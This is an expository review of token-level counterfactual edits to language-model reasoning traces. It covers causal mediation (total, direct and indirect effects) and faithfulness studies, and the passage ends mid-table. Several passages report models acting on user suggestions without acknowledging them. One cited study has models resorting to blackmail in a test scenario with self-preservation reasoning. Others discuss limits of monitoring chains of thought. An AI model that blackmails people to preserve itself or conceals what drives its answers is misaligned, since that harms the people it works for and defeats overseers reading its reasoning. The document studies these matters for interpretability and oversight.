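# Validity of Counterfactual Token-Level Interventions in Language Models

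## How language models generate text and what it means to edit a token

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and every token it writes becomes part of its input for the next one. Researchers can therefore change a word, a number or a sentence in what a model has already written and see how the model continues. Such a change is called a token edit. If changing a number halfway through a calculation changes the answer, the number had some influence on the answer. It is harder to establish how much influence it had, and by what route, because experiments that look alike, and sometimes share a name, handle the rest of the text differently.

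Suppose a user asks a model for 12 x 3 + 5 and the model writes "12 x 3 = 36. 36 + 5 = 41. Answer: 41". A researcher changes the first 36 to 38 and has the model continue from there. The model might use the 38 and answer 43, correct it back to 36, or answer 41 without mentioning the error. Each outcome suggests something different about how the model originally reached 41.

### From prefix to next token

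The prefix is all the text before a given position, including the user's prompt. The model's neural network takes the prefix as input and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "12 x 3 =" it might give 36 a probability of 0.97, 38 a probability of 0.01, and all other tokens a combined 0.02. A separate program, the sampler, then picks one token. *Heads or Tails* (2025) treats the sampler as a function of the distribution and a random number between 0 and 1. In this example, any number up to 0.97 could yield 36, and a number between 0.97 and 0.98 could yield 38. The chosen token joins the prefix, and the cycle repeats until the sampler picks a special token that marks the end.

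Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, write one turn of this cycle as three assignments:

$$D_i = f_D(S_{i-1}), \qquad T_i = f_T(D_i, U_i), \qquad S_i = S_{i-1} \circ T_i$$

Here $S_{i-1}$ is the prefix, $D_i$ is the distribution over next tokens, $T_i$ is the token drawn, $U_i$ is the fresh randomness the sampler uses at step $i$, and $\circ$ means "followed by". The network determines $f_D$, and $U_i$ is the only source of randomness.

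Because sampling is random, a model's output can change even without an edit. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, a model answers a question about its favorite color with blue, "the color of the sea". Given the same text up to "blue" again, the model may continue with "Thanks for asking" instead. Comparing a single output before an edit with a single output after it is therefore a poor way to measure the edit's effect. Some researchers remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding), while others keep it and draw many continuations from the same prefix.

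While processing a prefix, the network also computes vectors called keys and values for each token at every layer, and it uses them when it processes later tokens. These stored vectors, called the KV cache, are the model's internal state. The network can recompute all of them from the tokens, so when a researcher edits a prefix and runs the network on it afresh, no trace of the old 36 remains in the cache. But a token's keys and values depend on everything before it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) gives the example of a passage moved unchanged from one prompt to another, for which the network computes new keys and values.

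### Reasoning traces and prefill

Many of the edits researchers study change a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a model writes before its final answer. In early work, researchers obtained traces by prompting a model to think step by step. Developers now train reasoning models to write them by default.

A model can continue from an edited trace only if it receives the trace as its own unfinished writing. The usual method is prefill, which places text in the model's turn as if the model had written it. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, *Prefill Claude's response*, describes the ordinary commercial use, in which a developer supplies the opening words, for instance to force a format, and Claude continues from there. The same page states that prefill is unavailable in extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before it answers. A release note from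 the agent-software maker Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), adds that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support prefill at all. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have no such limit, and most published token edits use them.

The prefix does not record whether the model or someone else wrote each token. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) replaced the word "the" with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", every time one of 19 open-weight models wrote it. Fewer than 0.1% of the replies stated that a word had been switched. When the models commented on the odd word, they typically attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. Yet in all 19 models, the tokens just after a swap were less predictable, on average, than those in an unedited answer.

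### Observing a token and setting it

A small causal diagram helps here. "Prompt" stands for everything before the token in question.

```
prompt      →  token
prompt      →  later text
prompt      →  answer
token       →  later text
token       →  answer
later text  →  answer
```

In ordinary generation, all six arrows operate. A researcher who sets the token cuts the arrow from prompt to token and leaves the other five in place. Causal inference uses different notation for the two cases: $P(\text{answer} \mid \text{token} = 38)$ describes the answers in traces where 38 happened to appear, while $P(\text{answer} \mid do(\text{token} = 38))$ describes the answers when someone sets the token to 38. *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (2024) formally defines $do$ as replacing the mechanism that normally produces a variable's value with a fixed value.

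Accuracy in traces where an error occurs naturally can differ greatly from accuracy in traces where someone inserts it, because models make more errors on hard problems, which they also get wrong for unrelated reasons. In an invented example, a model attempts 1,000 easy problems and 1,000 hard ones, and makes a certain error in 1% of the easy traces and 20% of the hard ones. The error lowers accuracy by ten percentage points in both groups, from 95% to 85% on easy problems and from 50% to 40% on hard ones. Someone who sorts the finished traces by whether they contain the error finds about 42% correct with it and 75% without it, and may attribute the whole 33-point difference to the error. Someone who inserts the error into every trace and compares the results with error-free traces on the same problems finds 62.5% correct with it and 72.5% without it, which gives the true effect of ten points.

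The gap comes from comparing different prefixes, and it disappears when the prefix is held exactly fixed. The network computes its distribution from the tokens, regardless of how they were chosen, so a 38 that the sampler drew and a 38 that a researcher typed lead to the same distribution of continuations. The advantage of setting the token is that a researcher can put 38 after prefixes where the model would rarely or never have drawn it, but this creates problems of its own.

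Setting a token also leaves the direct causal path from prompt to answer intact. The model can still read "12 x 3" in the question and work it out again, or it may have memorized the product. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) points out more generally that an edit removes information from the context, but the model can retrieve the same information from its parameters. If the answer stays at 41 after the edit, the edit alone does not show whether the trace played no part or the model had another way to reach the answer.

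### Why researchers edit tokens

The oldest reason to edit a token is to learn whether a model's stated reasoning drives its answer. People would like to monitor models by reading their reasoning traces, which is of little use if the traces don't affect the answers. Reading alone can't show whether they do, because a model may write a sensible trace but take its answer from a shortcut in the question. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had twelve models fill in intermediate structures such as checklists, from which a fixed rule determines the right decision. On a fact-checking benchmark, the models' decisions matched their own checklists about 72% of the time. In only about 49% of cases did the decision both match the original checklist and follow the rule after the researchers flipped checklist entries.

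Edits can also help to locate what caused a particular action or failure, which may not be the text that seems most relevant. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) examined traces in which models resort to blackmail in a test scenario. Removing sentences about self-preservation, the apparent motive, barely changed how often the models went on to blackmail. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) shows a similar result in an agent that had to choose which files to move, given that some were locked. Replacing all of its reasoning with reasoning written for the opposite situation changed which files it moved, but editing only the explicit statements about the lock changed the move in just one pair of cases.

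A third use is tracing how errors spread. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems a model had solved correctly, corrupted one step, cut the trace there and let the model continue. They sorted the results into silent bypass, self-correction and error propagation. In the arithmetic example, these correspond to an unexplained 41, a correction back to 36, and 43. For Gemma-2-9B-IT, errors propagated in 3.9% of continuations on grade-school math, 22.3% on exam-style knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The comparison is imperfect because they altered numbers only in the math problems. But when they also altered numbers in harder multistep arithmetic, propagation reached 64.5%, so difficulty probably accounts for most of the gap.

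### The four tests of Lanham and colleagues

Much of this work descends from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which reports four tests of a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The early answering test cuts the trace short, for example after "12 x 3 = 36", and asks for the answer immediately. In the adding mistakes test, another model writes a faulty version of one sentence to replace the original, and the tested model then writes a new continuation of the trace. In the paraphrasing test, a model rewords the opening of the trace without seeing the question, and the tested model again writes the rest. The filler test replaces the entire trace with rows of dots.

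The model regenerates the later text in two of the four interventions, adding mistakes and paraphrasing. In the other two, early answering and filler, it goes straight to its answer with no reasoning after the intervention.

The four tests address three suspicions, with the first two tests addressing the same one. If cutting or corrupting the trace doesn't change the answer, the model may have reached its conclusion before the reasoning began. If dots work as well as words, the benefit of a trace comes from extra computation. If rewording the trace lowers accuracy, the phrasing may carry hidden information. Lanham and colleagues found little support for the last two suspicions, since dots did not improve accuracy and paraphrased traces did about as well as the originals. Results for the first varied widely by task. Cutting the trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on easy science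 questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. They also warned that they could not check these findings against the model's real reasoning, because they had no independent access to it.

Later work has questioned what such tests measure. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that they check whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not whether the explanation matches the model's underlying computation. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) found that none of the four tests beat chance on every model and task at telling faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

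### The choices in every experiment

Tests with the same name can use different procedures. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also reports a test called Adding Mistakes, but this test swaps one word for its antonym and keeps the rest of the trace word for word. The mistake can affect the answer through new reasoning in the 2023 version but not in the 2026 version, so the two estimate different causal effects. Any token edit requires deciding what to replace, what to replace it with, what to keep, and what to measure.

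| Experiment | Text replaced | Replacement | Later text | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues, adding mistakes | One sentence of the trace | A faulty version by another model | Regenerated | Whether the answer changes |
| Resck and colleagues, adding mistakes | One word of the trace | Its antonym, chosen by another model | Frozen | Mainly the drop in the original answer's probability |
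| Jia and Mu | One step of the trace | An altered number or operator, or a misleading claim | Regenerated | Bypass, self-correction or propagation |
| Cetoli | Every "the" in the reply | An unrelated word | Regenerated after each swap | Remarks on the word, coherence, correctness, predictability |

Replacements range from small errors to noise. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) includes edits such as changing 1.5 to 15, while *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) also uses random characters and unrelated Wikipedia text. An edit need not introduce an error. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), the replacement is a statement of confidence, such as 95% or 50%, placed right after a reasoning step. It also matters whether the model could plausibly have written the replacement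 itself, because Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences can understate or distort a step's influence.

The choice of outcome measure can change how the result of an edit is scored. In one example from Lanham and colleagues, the correct answer was 7.2%, and the inserted mistake changed a 24% to 20%. The model then reasoned to 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67%. A count of changed answers correctly records this as an effect of the edit, but a count of answers that match what the edited trace implies would record it as a failure to follow the trace.

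## Which effect is measured when later text is frozen or regenerated

Suppose a researcher changes the first 36 to 38 in "12 x 3 = 36. 36 + 5 = 41. Answer: 41". If the researcher freezes the next step, "36 + 5 = 41", the model generates only the answer, and the 38 can influence it only directly. If the researcher deletes that step, the model regenerates it, and may write "38 + 5 = 43" and answer 43. The 38 can then also affect the answer through the regenerated step, so the two procedures estimate different causal effects. Epidemiologists and statisticians defined these effects decades ago to study drugs and diseases.

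### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let $X$ be 1 if the researcher makes the edit and 0 otherwise, let $M$ be the later text, and let $Y$ be 1 if the final answer is wrong. The later text is a mediator, something through which the edit can act on the answer. $M_1$ and $M_0$ stand for the later text the model writes with and without the edit. $Y_x$ is the outcome when the researcher sets the token and leaves the later text to the model, and $Y_{x,m}$ is the outcome when the researcher also sets the later text to $m$. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines four effects, which in this notation are:

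$$\text{TE} = E[Y_1] - E[Y_0]$$

$$\text{CDE}(m) = E[Y_{1,m}] - E[Y_{0,m}]$$

$$\text{NDE} = E[Y_{1,M_0}] - E[Y_0]$$

$$\text{NIE} = E[Y_{0,M_1}] - E[Y_0]$$

The total effect (TE) is the change in the error rate when the edit can change everything after it. The controlled direct effect (CDE) is the change when the later text is fixed to the same $m$ in both cases, and it can depend on $m$. The natural direct effect (NDE) also keeps the edit from changing the later text, but it uses the text the model would have written without the edit, which varies from run to run. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the change when the token stays at 36 but the later text is what the model would have written after 38. There is no controlled indirect effect, because fixing the later text cannot stop the token from affecting the answer directly.

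Pearl illustrates the difference between controlled and natural effects with a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. Without treatment the patient takes no aspirin, and at that level the treatment does nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. If the patient takes aspirin whether treated or not, the treatment works, so the controlled direct effect at that dose is not zero. Text can behave the same way. Suppose a trace states a price early and a researcher changes it. The edit may well change the answer if the frozen text ends with "multiply by the price above", but it may not if the frozen text repeats the original price.

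Direct and indirect effects are hard to estimate in medicine. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) showed that a trial randomizing only the exposure cannot separate the two without special assumptions. When the exposure and the intermediate variable interact to cause disease, even randomizing both is not enough. The difficulty, Pearl explains, is that nobody can see how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment without treating that patient.

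With a language model, a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the edit as often as needed, save the later text from each run, and paste it after either version of the token. Pearl's method still requires that the chance events that shape the later text do not also affect the answer by another route. This holds for a fixed prompt because the sampler uses fresh randomness at every step. It can fail if a researcher pools easy and hard problems, so it is safer to compute the effects for each prompt and then average them.

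### The arithmetic trace with invented numbers

The following error rates are invented for illustration.

| First product | Later text | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | Original ("36 + 5 = 41") | 0.02 |
| 38 | Original ("36 + 5 = 41") | 0.10 |
| 36 | Uses 38 ("38 + 5 = 43") | 0.80 |
| 38 | Uses 38 ("38 + 5 = 43") | 0.95 |

Suppose also that when the model regenerates the later text after the edit, it uses 38 in 70% of runs and reproduces the original text in the other 30%. Without the edit, it never uses 38.

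When the later text is regenerated after the edit, the chance of a wrong answer is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.695. Without the edit it is 0.02, so the total effect is 0.675.

With the original text frozen, the edit raises the chance of a wrong answer from 0.02 to 0.10, a controlled direct effect of 0.08. The natural direct effect is also 0.08, because unedited runs always contain the original text. With the text that uses 38 frozen instead, the edit raises the chance from 0.80 to 0.95, a controlled direct effect of 0.15.

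To calculate the natural indirect effect, we keep the token at 36 and draw the later text from the mix that the edit would have produced. The chance of a wrong answer is then 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.566, which is 0.546 above the baseline.

The direct effect of 0.08 and the indirect effect of 0.546 add up to 0.626, which is 0.049 short of the total. The missing part is an interaction. The edit adds 0.15 to the chance of an error when the later text uses 38, but only 0.08 when it doesn't, and this extra 0.07 arises in 70% of runs:

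$$0.675 = 0.08 + 0.546 + 0.7 \times (0.15 - 0.08)$$

Whether the 0.049 interaction counts as part of the direct or the indirect effect is a matter of convention. Pearl proves that the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse change keeps the edit and restores the original later text, which lowers the chance of an error from 0.695 to 0.10. The indirect effect measured this way is 0.595, which includes the interaction.

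*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) adopts that convention for software agents. It defines the direct effect of a step by holding every later action fixed to what the agent did in the original run, and it defines the mediated effect as the total effect minus the direct effect. Under these definitions, 88% of the effect in the arithmetic example is mediated, while the natural indirect effect is 81%. An earlier version of the paper reported that the mediated effect matched total minus direct almost perfectly, but this can't validate the estimates because the code computes the mediated effect by that same subtraction. The later version drops the number for this reason and instead compares its estimates with a hand calculation for an artificial chain of steps.

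The 88% is also the share of the edit's effect that restoring the original later text would prevent (0.595 of 0.675). Robins and Greenland point out that a suitable trial can estimate how much of an exposure's harm could be prevented by controlling the intermediate, even when direct and indirect effects can't be separated.

An effect can consist entirely of interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats Pearl and Mackenzie's example of a drug that activates certain proteins and then attacks a disease together with them. The drug works, but its direct effect is zero because it is useless without the activated proteins, and its indirect effect is zero because the activated proteins are useless without the drug.

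### What each procedure estimates

Regenerating the later text estimates the total effect of an edit. Lanham and colleagues' adding mistakes test and Jia and Mu's experiment both do this. The baseline has to come from regenerated text as well. If a researcher edits only traces that ended in a correct answer and compares the new answers with the old ones, the baseline error rate is zero by selection. On a problem that the model solves half the time, an edit that does nothing could then seem to cause an error in up to half of the runs.

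Freezing the later text, as Resck and colleagues do in their version of adding mistakes, estimates a controlled direct effect at that text. Averaging over many traces that the model wrote itself, each frozen at its own original text, estimates the natural direct effect. The effect is "direct" only in the sense that it does not pass through changes in the later words. The network still recomputes its internal state for every frozen token after the edit, and the effect may pass through those states.

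Neither procedure yields the natural indirect effect, which requires pasting text written under one condition into the other. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, did this with a hint in the prompt as the edit and the whole reasoning trace as the mediator. One hint read "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", with the letter pointing to an answer the model had not chosen. They generated traces with and without the hint and measured the probability of the hinted answer in three combinations:

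- no hint, with a trace written without it (the baseline)
- the hint, with a trace written without it (minus the baseline, the direct effect)
- no hint, with a trace written under the hint (minus the baseline, the indirect effect)

They studied traces that never mention the hint, an omission that other researchers had treated as evidence that the stated reasoning was unfaithful. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero in all three small models they tested, on all three benchmarks, so the traces carried some of the hint's influence without naming it. The direct effect was generally larger when the prompt's metadata gave away the answer, but the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the suggested option.

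Neither formula includes the combination of hint and hinted trace, so the two effects may not add up to the total. The AI judge that decided whether a trace mentioned the hint detected only 31% of the mentions that human annotators found, so some of the traces it classified as not mentioning the hint probably did.

### Why a small frozen effect does not make a token unimportant

In the arithmetic example, the 38 raises the error rate by eight percentage points when the later text is frozen and by 67.5 points when it is regenerated. Both numbers are correct, but only the larger one includes the effect of the model adding 5 to the 38. The smaller one therefore doesn't show that the model hardly uses its intermediate result.

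A model that uses its trace exactly as written should also show a small frozen effect. Suppose the model computes 36, uses it to write "36 + 5 = 41", and then reads the answer off that line. If that line is frozen, changing the earlier 36 should make little difference, because the model can still read 41 from it. The frozen line also contains its own copy of the 36, which the edit leaves unchanged. Early steps in a long trace may therefore show small frozen effects whether or not the stated reasoning drives the answer, so the test does not distinguish the two cases.

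Freezing later text can also overstate an effect, because direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs. Pearl gives an example from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, in which a birth-control pill may cause thrombosis directly but also prevents pregnancies, which themselves encourage thrombosis. In a reasoning trace, a model that regenerates the text after an error may write "wait, 12 x 3 is 36" and correct it. Freezing the text prevents this correction, so the error can look more harmful than it would be in ordinary use.

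Whether to regenerate or freeze the later text should depend on the research question. Regenerating it measures the total effect, which is relevant to what would have happened had the model made a particular mistake. To test whether an early statement still directly influences the model's output after the model has written out its working, researchers need a direct effect, measured with the later text frozen, and they should report which text they froze.

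### One token changed, the next 199 kept

A researcher can also freeze part of the later text and regenerate the rest. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this with the first token of the reasoning trace and measured the length of the trace. They used three models trained on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1: Qwen-1.5B, Qwen-7B and Llama-8B.

Without intervention, these models open with Okay, Alright, To or First in 92% to 97% of traces on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and in at least 99.8% on three other benchmarks. Traces that open with Okay or Alright are much longer on average than those that open with To or First. The questions could have explained this difference if the models opened with Okay mostly on hard ones. Liu and colleagues therefore forced each of the four openings onto every question, and found a length difference similar to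 the one in the unforced traces on all four benchmarks.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the opening word affects a trace's length only by steering the next few sentences. They took traces with a forced opening, changed only the first token, kept everything else up to position $K$ (from 50 to 200) word for word, and let the model continue. Their baseline averaged the remaining lengths of the original ending and two new continuations of the unedited prefix. If the opening word had no other effect on length, the swap would have made no difference to the remaining length.

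It made a large difference. These are the GSM8K results for traces that had opened with Okay or Alright, with $K$ = 200, so that 199 tokens after the opening stayed the same:

| Model | Unedited | Opening changed to "To" | Opening changed to "First" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 1,461 tokens left, 88.6% correct | 419 tokens, 86.3% | 525 tokens, 86.9% |
| Qwen-7B | 1,019 tokens left, 94.8% correct | 483 tokens, 93.7% | 347 tokens, 94.5% |
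| Llama-8B | 1,348 tokens left, 89.0% correct | 683 tokens, 86.6% | 666 tokens, 85.9% |

In one problem about a pet shop, Qwen-7B originally wrote 659 tokens after position 200, checking several times that the owner sold 110 goldfish. With "Okay" changed to "First", it wrote 224 tokens and gave the same answer.

The reverse swap, changing "To" or "First" to "Okay", lengthened traces. It raised the remaining length from 48 tokens to 510 for Qwen-1.5B, but only from 43 to 75 for Qwen-7B. These figures come from an unusual group, since only about a third of the questions produced a trace that opened with "To" or "First" and reached 200 tokens. The effect also depends on the task. With $K$ = 200, switching to a short opening cut the remaining length by 15% to 42% on logic problems, but by only 5% to 13% on programming problems.

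Swapping the first token while freezing the next 199 measures a direct effect with respect to those 199 tokens and a total effect with respect to everything after them. The published lengths allow a rough estimate of how much of the effect freezing blocks. For Qwen-1.5B on GSM8K, complete traces average about 1,660 tokens when they open with "Okay" or "Alright" and about 170 when they open with "To" or "First", so the total effect is roughly 1,490 tokens. The swap still removes about 1,300 tokens when 49 later tokens are frozen, and about 990 when 199 are frozen. Some of this decline is mechanical, because a 200-token prefix is already longer than the average complete trace that opens with "To" or "First".

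The edited prefix can read oddly because the model wrote the kept text after a different opening. The goldfish trace, for example, now begins "First, so I need to figure out". Such an edit might confuse a model and make it stop early, but a general breakdown is unlikely, since accuracy fell by at most 3.1 percentage points in the table above. Longer reasoning sometimes raised accuracy a great deal. On MATH-500, a harder set of math problems, Llama-8B went from 58.6% to 78.1% correct when Okay replaced a short opening and the next 49 tokens stayed fixed. These results don't rule out a subtler reaction to an unusual prefix.

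### Where the first token acts

To find the positions at which the opening word matters, Liu and colleagues ran each model over the same trace twice, once with First at the start and once with Okay, and compared the next-token distributions at every position. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate:

$$J_t = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p_t^{\text{First}} \,\|\, m_t) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p_t^{\text{Okay}} \,\|\, m_t), \qquad m_t = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_t^{\text{First}} + p_t^{\text{Okay}})$$

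Here $p_t$ is the distribution over the next token after position $t$, $m_t$ is the average of the two distributions, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another.

At most positions the opening made almost no difference. The most sensitive 10% of positions accounted for 69% to 82% of the total divergence on the two math benchmarks. These positions were more common early in the trace but also occurred late. The network tended to attend more to the first token at these positions (attention is the mechanism by which it draws on earlier tokens). This correlation is moderate, between 0.32 and 0.40, and does not by itself show that the attention contributes to the sensitivity.

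Whenever the divergence at a position exceeded a threshold, Liu and colleagues blocked all attention from that position to the first token. This cut the difference in length between First and Okay traces by 51% to 96% on the math benchmarks. For one question about a sister's age, Qwen-7B had written 125 tokens after First and 1,030 after Okay. With blocking, it wrote 178 and 168. As a control, they blocked every third position regardless of sensitivity. This affected more positions but reduced the difference less, so the choice of positions matters. The exception was the programming benchmark, where blocking every third position worked better for two of the three models.

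The other intervention did not change attention. The trace kept its original opening, but at sensitive positions the model sampled its next token from the distribution it would have had under the other opening. Sampling from the "Okay" distribution made "First" traces 3.7 to 7.9 times as long, and sampling from the "First" distribution shortened "Okay" traces by 53% to 90%. In one setting, Llama-8B on MATH-500, doing this at 0.8% of positions was enough. This is close to what Pearl calls a path-specific effect, in which a change reaches some parts of a system while the others behave as if nothing had changed.

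Together, the two interventions suggest how one word can affect text far beyond it. The opening directly affects the choice of token at a few positions, and each of those choices then alters the text that follows. The evidence concerns the sensitive positions as a group, so it is unclear which of them matter most. Since all three models learned from the same parent model, other model families may behave differently.

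### Comparing predictions along a fixed response

The scan that Liu and colleagues used to find sensitive positions is useful well beyond opening words. A researcher runs the model over one finished response under two conditions and compares the predictions token by token. The comparison shows where in the text a change has its effect, without sampling noise.

In the arithmetic trace, such a comparison would show a large shift just after the edited step, because the edit makes the model continue with 38 in 70% of runs instead of always continuing with 36. The final answer barely moves because the frozen text keeps the 36, so measuring only the answer would miss this shift. The comparison can't show what would happen after the model wrote 38, because the frozen text never continues to "38 + 5".

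There is an exact relation between these frozen comparisons and the total effect on the text. Let $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ be the original and changed prompts, and let $y_{<t}$ be the response before position $t$. By the chain rule for the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(y \mid \tilde{x}) \,\|\, P(y \mid x)\big) = E_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})} \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid \tilde{x}, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

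The left side measures how much changing the prompt alters the distribution of whole responses. The right side adds up the differences at single positions, each with the earlier text held fixed. The two sides are equal only when the right side is averaged over responses that the model writes under the changed prompt. For a single response, or for responses written under the original prompt, the sum can be quite different from the left side. A large total doesn't necessarily mean that the answer changed, because rewording also adds to it.

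In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of comparison to a suggestion in the prompt. They gave two open-weight models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, stories about personal conflicts and asked whether the author was in the wrong. In one condition, the prompt also included the sentence "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." When the models regenerated their responses, the suggestion lowered agreement with the community's verdicts from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma and from 72.3% to 62.5% for DeepSeek. Yet a search of 500 responses per model found only 4 from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek that acknowledged the suggestion.

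For each story they generated one response with the suggestion and one without it, and scored both responses under both prompts. This partly addresses the problem of the fork, because each response was actually produced under one of the two conditions. At every position they compared only the most probable tokens under either prompt, plus the token in the response. These tokens covered at least about 99.3% of the probability at 90% of positions.

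They then looked for where the network carries the suggestion's influence. They trained a small module to adjust the network's activations, its intermediate numerical values, until the predictions under one prompt matched those under the other, and noted which adjustments mattered most. Many of the most important adjustments were at the wording of the question and at filler tokens such as line breaks, indents and punctuation, where a reader of the trace would be unlikely to look.

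To test this in the unmodified model, Im and colleagues copied the activations at those tokens from one condition into the other. This closed 16.2% of the gap between the two sets of predictions for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek. Copying at the same number of random tokens closed much less, so the location matters. Im and colleagues call the share these tokens carry substantial, but more than four fifths of the gap remained. The predictions did shift in recognizable ways. In one story, for example, undoing the suggestion made Gemma more likely to write that the author felt "guilt" after an apology, and less likely to write "suspicious".

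## What happens when frozen text repeats or contradicts the edit

Changing the first 36 to 38 but freezing "36 + 5 = 41" leaves both the old value and the answer in the trace. The trace now reads "12 x 3 = 38. 36 + 5 = 41," which contradicts itself. A model that still answers 41 may have copied it from the second equation, or the contradiction may have led it to recompute the product from the question and discard the 38.

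### When the text already contains the answer

A stated answer can account for most of the effect that an editing test measures. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) took solutions to GSM8K problems that end with a line such as "The answer is 24" and corrupted the last third of each, for example by adding one to the numbers and swapping operators. Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, then read the solution and gave an answer. Across 300 problems, the corruption lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia deleted only the answer line, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points, from 96% to 92%. Almost all of the larger drop therefore came from altering the stated answer rather than the calculations.

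In Garcia's 60 synthetic problems, the early steps define the key quantities and the last steps do not restate the answer. Corrupting the first third of the steps did the most damage, lowering accuracy by 77 points. A researcher who corrupted only the standard solutions, where corrupting late steps does more damage, might conclude that the model does its important reasoning near the end. The synthetic problems differ from GSM8K in other ways too, so the comparison with and without the answer line gives cleaner evidence.

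For such experiments, Garcia recommends measuring accuracy from the question alone, recording where the text states the answer, and corrupting every part of the trace. Without the question-only measurement, a model that can solve the problem unaided will look as if it ignores its reasoning.

Longer traces often state the answer several times. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) deleted every sentence that stated the answer or was enough by itself to produce it, then asked the model to answer immediately from the remaining text. They had already excluded problems that the models could usually answer without reasoning. On HARP, a set of challenging math problems, their counts imply that the remaining text was enough for 68% of the correct traces by GPT-OSS-20B, but for only 33% to 43% of those by four other models.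 For most of their correct traces, then, those four models needed the deleted sentences to answer correctly right away.

### When the edited text contradicts itself

After the edit, the arithmetic trace contains two values for the same product, and the question supports one of them. The model's answer depends on how much it relies on the first line and on how it resolves the conflict. Two models could rely on their traces equally and still get different scores because one gives more weight to the question.

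Garcia tested conflicts by putting a wrong answer after correct reasoning, as in "12 x 3 = 36. 36 + 5 = 41. The answer is 44." Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave that wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 did so in 30%, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 in about 1%. An editing test that compares models of different sizes may therefore partly measure how the models handle contradictions.

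The edit can also contradict the prompt. When Somov and colleagues edited a checklist, a query or a program trace, the original claim, table or program remained in the prompt. The largest model they tested, Qwen3-235B, predicted program outputs that matched its own trace in 74% of cases. When they changed the value of one variable in the trace, its prediction matched the altered trace in only 17%. The model could compute the output directly from the program, so it may have ignored a plainly false value. It may still have used its trace when the trace was correct.

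Somov and colleagues also varied how firmly the prompt told two 8-billion-parameter models to follow the edited structure. The standard prompt did not mention edits. A second version told the model to prefer the structure whenever it conflicted with the original context, and a third called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". They counted the cases in which the decision matched the structure both before and after the edit:

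| Task | Qwen-3 8B: standard, firm, firmest | Llama-3.1 8B: standard, firm, firmest |
|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 52%, 62%, 63% | 27%, 21%, 17% |
| Fact-checking | 31%, 31%, 21% | 26%, 28%, 35% |
| Checking statements against tables | 19%, 18%, 19% | 17%, 9%, 9% |
| Predicting program output | 30%, 30%, 30% | 22%, 25%, 25% |

Firmer instructions had no consistent effect. Qwen improved by 11 points on chemistry grading, but its consistency before any edit rose by the same amount, from 63% to 74%, so the improvement doesn't show that Qwen deferred more to edits.

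Giving the models a tool changed the results far more. The models had to pass the structure to a program, which made the decision by applying the task's fixed rule. The gap between consistency before the edit and consistency both before and after it then fell below three points in most settings. This shows that the models could read and reproduce the edited structure. But because the program made the decision, this test doesn't measure whether the edit would influence a decision the models made themselves.

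Somov and colleagues mostly found that models followed edits that introduced errors more often than edits that corrected them. If models simply relied on the input, they should have readily followed the corrections. However, a correction is possible only where the model got the structure wrong, so the corrected cases were probably harder.

### Three ways to repair the edited text

Each of the usual remedies removes part of the problem, as the arithmetic trace shows.

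| Procedure | Edited text | What improves | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one value and freeze the rest | 12 x 3 = 38. 36 + 5 = 41. | Nothing | A copy of the old value, the old answer, and a contradiction |
| Cut the text after the edit | 12 x 3 = 38. | No later copies and no conflict between lines | Conflict with the question; unfinished working |
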